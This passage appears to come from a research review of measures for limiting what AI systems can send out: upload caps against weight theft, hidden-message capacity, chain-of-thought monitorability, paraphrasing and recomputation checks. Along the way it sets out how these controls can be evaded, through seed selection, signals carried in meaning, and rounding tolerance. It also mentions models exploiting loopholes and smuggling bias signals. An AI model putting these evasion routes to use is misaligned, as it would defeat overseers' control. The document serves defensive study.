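where W is the size of the weights and U is the most data that can leave in a day. The developer knows W exactly. That is a big advantage over Armstrong and O'Rourke's limit, which depends on an unknown minimum length for a harmful message.

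The difficulty is that U has to be large enough for customers' answers. Ryan Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* that this might be manageable for a developer's best model. A developer that expected to generate vastly more text than it trained on would probably do better to spend more on training. A common recipe uses about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, so the text a model generates in its lifetime should exceed the size of its weights by a few orders of magnitude at most. Text also compresses much better than weights do.

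Greenblatt imagined a model with 100 TB of weights that writes a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people. If compression reduced each token to 0.1 bits, the books would take up 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights. That rate was optimistic, since an experiment in the same post got below 1 bit per token but was unlikely to reach 0.1 without further measures. At 1 bit per token, the books would take up 100 TB, as much as the weights.

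Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply prevent theft of a model's weights over the network, and about a 60% chance that limiting and compressing uploads would be a useful line of defense. Someone could still carry the weights out of the building, or use the model inside the data center without permission.

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues later estimated, in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026), that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a leading model's weights are also about 1 TB. A limit high enough to let all that text through would therefore let a thief copy out the weights in about a day.

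Their figure for daily text is uncertain. They start from 1 trillion tokens a day on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. They count half of these as output and assume that OpenAI produces four times as much output. At their 2 bytes per token, that is 4 TB a day, which would cut the delay to six hours. But a commenter thought that only about 10% of tokens were output, which brings the total down to 0.8 TB. The commenter estimated 1 to 10 TB of text per data center per day and 1 to 10 TB for the weights. With those ranges, the delay could be anywhere from two and a half hours to ten days.

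Compression allows a tighter limit. A small model on each side of the connection can predict most of the text, so the data center needs to send only what the small model gets wrong. The table gives Rinberg and colleagues' rough estimates for stealing a 1 TB model when customers receive 1 TB of text a day. The compression rates come from different kinds of text.

| How the text leaves the data center | Size compared with the original | Days to steal the weights |
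|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 100% | 1 |
| Compressed with a general model | 18% | 5 |
| Compressed with models adapted to each topic | 9% | 10 |
| Shortened by the AI, then compressed | 3% | 20 |
| As ten yes-or-no answers | 0.4% or less | 250 |

In the last method, a weaker model outside the data center drafts an answer and asks the stronger model ten yes-or-no questions about it. The method isn't ready for use. On the easier tests, it fixed 23% to 72% of the problems that the weaker model got wrong but the stronger one could solve, and on harder tests it fixed 7% to 38%.

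Even 250-fold compression would not meet Greenblatt's most ambitious goal of sending out less data over a model's lifetime than its weights contain. A year of text at 1 TB a day would compress to about 1.5 TB, which is more than the model's 1 TB of weights.

The estimates assume that the thief uses all the outgoing data, but customers would then stop getting answers and notice. A thief who took a tenth of it would need ten times as long. Hiding the weights in normal answers would be slower still, and Greenblatt expected users to notice if the answers became strange. Rinberg and colleagues see the limit mainly as a way to give people time to detect and stop a theft. They also value its simplicity, because a rate limit takes fewer than 200 lines of code, or a cable that can't carry data any faster.

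Anthropic described the controls it adopted in May 2025 as "preliminary" and did not state the rate. They are among more than 100 security controls. The company expects limits to become low enough that stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had taken over much of its systems. It also reports that setting the limits had the side benefit of forcing it to learn how data leaves those systems.

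### Protection in proportion to the payload

The formula for the weights applies to any hidden message. A length limit delays a message in proportion to its size, so it protects well against leaks of large files but hardly at all against short signals. The table uses the earlier estimate that a fifty-word reply can hide about 117 bits, and assumes 50 replies a day to one user.

| Payload | Size in bits | Fifty-word replies needed | Time for one user |
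|---|---|---|---|
| A yes or no | 1 | 1 | Less than a day |
| A 128-bit encryption key | 128 | 2 | Less than a day |
| 500 words of ordinary prose | 2,400 | 21 | Less than a day |
| A 100-megabyte model add-on | 800 million | 7 million | About 370 years |
| The weights of a 1 TB model | 8 trillion | 68 billion | About 3.7 million years |

Protecting the weights requires a limit on the whole service, not just on each user, because someone could collect replies from many users. If 100 million people each received 50 replies a day and someone could collect them all, the same 68 billion replies would take two weeks. For the first three payloads, a limit on the service would be useless, because any total high enough for ordinary customers would also allow a few dozen short replies.

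Persuasion doesn't follow this rule as neatly, because changing someone's mind doesn't take a fixed number of bits. Each extra claim adds less than the one before, and the effect of a conversation mostly fades within months. How often the AI can return to the subject matters more, so a limit on each user's daily or weekly use is a better safeguard than a cap on the length of each reply.

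## What short outputs cost, and limits on choice instead

A cap on length removes useful text as well as harmful text, and the useful text includes explanations readers need to check an answer. Tournament chess players who saw an adviser's choice without the reasons for it couldn't tell good advice from bad. A sentence of explanation might have given them something to test. But explanations help only readers who examine them, and people followed ChatGPT's advice on the trolley dilemma about as often without an argument as with one.

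### Correcting a false belief

Persuasion can also do good, and *Just the Facts* tested how brevity affects one beneficial use. In the first experiment, 1,290 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed, gave their reasons, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, averaging 82. GPT-4 then tried to talk them out of the belief by responding to those reasons, and they rated their confidence again. The researchers gave different groups different versions of the AI.

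| Version of the AI | Average fall in belief, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 | 8.7 to 13.1 |
| As short as possible | 13.8 | 9.6 to 18.1 |
| Told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 | 7.9 to 15.3 |
| Told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 | 1.4 to 6.3 |

The short version used about half as many words as the standard one and did no worse. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, so it may have missed a moderate loss.

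Removing the facts reduced the effect far more. That version still included statements that the theory was false, and it used more stories and appeals to empathy, but it had only about a third of the standard effect.

A strict cap would remove facts as well as words. The AI sent three replies per conversation, and even in the short version they averaged nearly 200 words each. Three fifty-word replies would total only 150 words. At the short version's rate of about three checkable claims per 100 words, they would contain four or five claims instead of 18. The experiment doesn't show whether that would be enough.

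In a second experiment with 903 people, a single message tailored to the person's reasons kept an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect (58% to 101%). Limiting the number of turns would probably reduce this effect less than limiting the evidence in each turn.

A strict word cap may weaken an AI's ability to correct false beliefs more than its ability to steer people. A few words can still sway undecided people, but those who firmly held a false belief hardly changed their minds without facts.

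### Why overseers want longer reasoning

A limit on all output tokens also shortens a reasoning model's chain of thought, the text it writes before its answer. The most important reader of this text is often an overseer, a person or second AI model that looks for signs of cheating or deception, and the limit leaves the overseer with less to read.

Monitorability is how well an overseer can predict a model's behavior from what the overseer can observe, such as the model's chain of thought. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measures two parts of it. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the chain of thought contains all the reasoning needed to reach the same output. A chain of thought consisting only of "the answer is 5" would be perfectly legible but contain none of the reasoning.

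OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports tests in 24 environments. In some, the researchers changed something about the task and checked whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning why the model's behavior had changed. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did much better than monitors that read only the model's actions and answers.

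A small model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly and is easier to monitor, but it needs more computing power. OpenAI calls this extra computation a "monitorability tax". Another option is to ask the model a follow-up question, such as whether it used a hint. In preliminary tests, this helped most when the model had reasoned briefly. Monitors gained less when they saw only the model's follow-up answer than when they also saw its new reasoning.

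Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, measured what happens when training rewards short reasoning. They had an open model, gpt-oss-120b, answer each science question eight times. If all eight answers were correct, any response longer than the median lost reward:

penalty = (ℓ − median length) / (longest length − median length)

where ℓ is the length of the response. If the median is 600 tokens and the longest response is 1,000, an 800-token response loses half its reward. An AI judge then scored the model's reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility and coverage, and the researchers combined the two by taking the square root of their product.

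| Training to be brief | Median reasoning length | Monitorability on science questions | Science questions correct | Competition math correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 681 tokens | 3.79 | 50.4% | 77.9% |
| 100 steps | 315 tokens | 3.62 | 46.5% | 60.8% |
| 200 steps | 230 tokens | 3.48 | 44.3% | 58.8% |

The lengths come from a separate test on the same kind of question. Reasoning became about two thirds shorter, but the monitorability score fell by only 8%. The model's accuracy fell more, especially in math. However, the score is a judge's opinion of how clear and complete the reasoning is, and it could drop only slightly even if the reasoning left out the one step an overseer needed to see.

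Anwar and colleagues report that further training to make the reasoning more informative recovered 56% of the loss on science questions and kept 80% of the reduction in length. In another comparison in the same paper, the retrained model scored 3.47, slightly below its starting score of 3.48, so the size of the recovery is uncertain.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weak models the opening part of a stronger model's reasoning and checked whether it helped them reach the right answer. Of the 12 open models tested this way, Kimi K2 Thinking ranked first with some of the longest reasoning, while Magistral Small ranked last with some of the shortest. The ranking stayed fairly similar after the researchers adjusted for length (a correlation of 0.73), so the content of the reasoning matters as well as its length.

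### Where shorter reasoning was easier to monitor

Other experiments found the opposite. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained a small model on math with three different caps on the length of its responses. A monitor then had to tell from the reasoning whether a hint in the question had influenced the answer. The score is

share of influenced answers caught × share of uninfluenced answers cleared

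A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The average score was highest with the tightest cap, at 0.36 for 4,096 tokens, compared with 0.34 for 6,144 and 0.29 for 8,192. None of these averages was far above guessing.

*Side effects of length penalty in RL* (2026), a write-up of experiments on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, also found that models trained to be brief more often acknowledged in their reasoning that they had relied on a hint. About 59% of the increase remained after the researchers accounted for the change in text length.

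The same training also made one model more likely to take shortcuts. Asked to count the spelling errors in a long text, the original model checked every word and was right 94% of the time. The model trained to be brief was right 84% of the time, partly because it sometimes checked whole paragraphs at once.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Mentioning a hint takes one sentence, so a model can reveal the hint's influence and still leave out many of the steps that coverage measures. The caps were also generous for output-length limits. The tightest one in the study by Xiong and colleagues allowed about 3,000 words, and none of these studies limited reasoning to fifty. The results also depend on how researchers define openness. An earlier study found that length penalties made models less open, but it counted any mention of the hint, while the write-up counted only reasoning that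 relied on it.

Overseers can also use shortened reasoning as a test. Wang et al. (2026), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, point out that a model exploiting a loophole can score well after only a small part of its usual reasoning, because it isn't solving the problem. On math, measuring how early the score rises improved detection by more than 65% over their strongest monitor that read the reasoning. The test needs the full reasoning, so it doesn't support capping reasoning length.

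Shorter reasoning can also affect safety more directly. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 400 harmful requests to Qwen3-8B. The model normally responded safely to 68.8% of them, but to about 58% after one type of training for brevity. Adding "Be concise." to its instructions lowered the figure to 63.0%, but also slightly reduced how often it completed harmful multi-step tasks. With a different model, a method designed to preserve safe behavior shortened the reasoning and raised the share of safe responses from 71.5% to 82.2%. The effect on safety therefore depends on how developers shorten the reasoning.

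A developer can avoid most of these drawbacks by capping the answer users see but not the reasoning. According to Roytburg and colleagues, several commercial models already give users only a summary of their reasoning. If outsiders can read the full reasoning, messages can be hidden there too, and a cap on the answer won't prevent that.

### Answers from a vetted list

Developers can also leave length alone and restrict the system's choice of what to write. The strictest way is to make it pick from answers that people have already approved, as the low-bandwidth oracle does.

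Limiting output makes an AI less useful. Ten yes-or-no answers from a strong model left many of a weaker model's mistakes uncorrected. A list also can't address a person's own reasons for believing something, which the AI in the conspiracy experiments used to choose its evidence.

Reviewers also don't control which approved answer the system picks, and the network in the face experiment passed on its bias through that choice.

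### Rewriting by a second model

A second AI model can rewrite every reply in its own words before anyone reads it. This keeps the meaning roughly the same but destroys any message hidden in the original wording. Researchers saw this happen when they paraphrased the text that hid 128-bit secrets.

A sender who expects the reply to be rewritten can use a code that survives editing, but such codes carry very little information. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that even the highest-capacity watermarks built to withstand changes carry about one bit per block of text, and that a block needs roughly 128 bits of entropy. The three chat models measured earlier produced 0.67 to 1.59 bits of entropy per token, so one block would take about 60 to 145 words. A fifty-word reply would therefore carry less than one bit, compared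 with 44 to 104 bits if nobody rewrote it.

Rewriting and a length limit could therefore work well together. A sender would need several short replies to deliver even one bit reliably. This estimate is based on existing watermarks, but a better code might carry more.

A faithful rewrite can't remove a signal that is part of the meaning. The model that summarized loan applications signaled nationality by describing some applicants more negatively, and an accurate paraphrase would still be negative. If two parties have agreed that recommending an Italian restaurant means "yes", the recommendation means "yes" however it is worded.

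A persuasive argument also survives rewriting. Even a rewriter that removed every attempt to persuade and kept the facts might achieve little, because the AI in *Just the Facts* was about as effective when told only to inform. However, the study changed one AI's instructions and didn't test a rewriter.

The second model can introduce mistakes when it rewrites the first model's output, and it can't freely reword code, quotations or figures. Overseers also have to trust it. A model from the same family as the first might share its tendencies and preserve a signal that an unrelated model would destroy.

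### Recomputing the output

Overseers can also run the model again and check that it produces the same text. This works because the software generates the model's random choices from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence.

Suppose the next word is "cold" with probability 0.9 or "wet" with probability 0.1. The software generates a number between 0 and 1, then writes "cold" if the number is below 0.9 and "wet" otherwise. If the number is 0.42, the word has to be "cold". A second computer with the same model, prompt and seed can confirm this.

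Recomputation can catch even a perfectly hidden message because it checks each word choice separately instead of looking for unusual word frequencies. If a thief makes the software write "wet" when the number 0.42 should have produced a different word, the mismatch is evidence, even though "wet" is a normal word to find there.

Two honest runs don't always match, because computers can differ slightly in how they round numbers. If one run computes the probability of "cold" as 0.9000 and the other as 0.8999, a draw of 0.89995 gives different words. The checker has to tolerate these small mismatches, and a thief can hide a little information in them. Rinberg and colleagues handle this by estimating how likely each token was, given the seed and the normal amount of rounding error.

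The check is meant to stop someone who has taken over a company's servers from smuggling out model weights inside ordinary replies. On a model with 30 billion parameters, it cut the information a thief could send to less than 0.5% of the original amount. The paper estimates that stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. A limit on total outgoing data also slows theft, and the check would add to that delay.

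The rate of false alarms is less clear. The paper's abstract puts it below 1 in 100, while the introduction gives 1 in 10,000. If the rate applies to each token, up to 48% of fifty-word replies would trigger a false alarm at the first rate, and fewer than 1% at the second.

Checking a reply is typically three to ten times faster than writing it, because a model can process a finished reply in one pass instead of one token at a time. The checker can run on a separate, better protected computer, and it also reveals ordinary software faults.

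The check works only if the thief can't control the seed. A thief who could generate 1,024 honest replies from different seeds and choose which one to send could hide 10 bits in each reply, and every reply would pass the check.

Recomputation also doesn't help if the model itself manipulates users. It confirms that a reply is what the model would have written, so a deceptive argument passes as easily as an honest one. If the model has learned to hide messages, those pass too, because the second run would produce the same hidden message. Rinberg and colleagues state that their method offers no defense if revealing the weights is the model's intended behavior.

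### How the measures compare

In the table, "untested" means none of the studies described so far measured the combination, and "by design" means the result follows from how the measure works.

| Measure | Argued persuasion | Brief steering | Hidden content | Dangerous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty-word cap | Effect fell from 13.9 to 9.7 points, though replies were also slower (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*) | Weak: autocomplete suggestions of a sentence or less shifted opinions | Partial: about 44 to 104 bits still fit in a chatbot's reply | Untested; a short correction would fit |
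| Vetted list | Untested; reviewers could remove arguments beforehand | Weak: one-bit answers raised "more sad" judgments from 49.9% to 61.4% | Strong by design: at most 10 bits from 1,024 answers | Untested; a "yes" could still confirm a plan |
| Rewriting by a second model | Untested; facts persuaded about as well without an instruction to persuade (*Just the Facts*) | Untested; a recommendation would survive | Strong against signals in wording: wrong bits rose from 12.8% to 48.7%. None by design against signals in meaning | Untested; accurate rewriting would keep the facts |
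| Recomputation | None by design if the argument is the model's own | None by design if the suggestion is the model's own | Strong against tampered software: under 0.5% of the information remained (Rinberg and colleagues). None by design if the model hides the message | None by design if the answer is the model's own |
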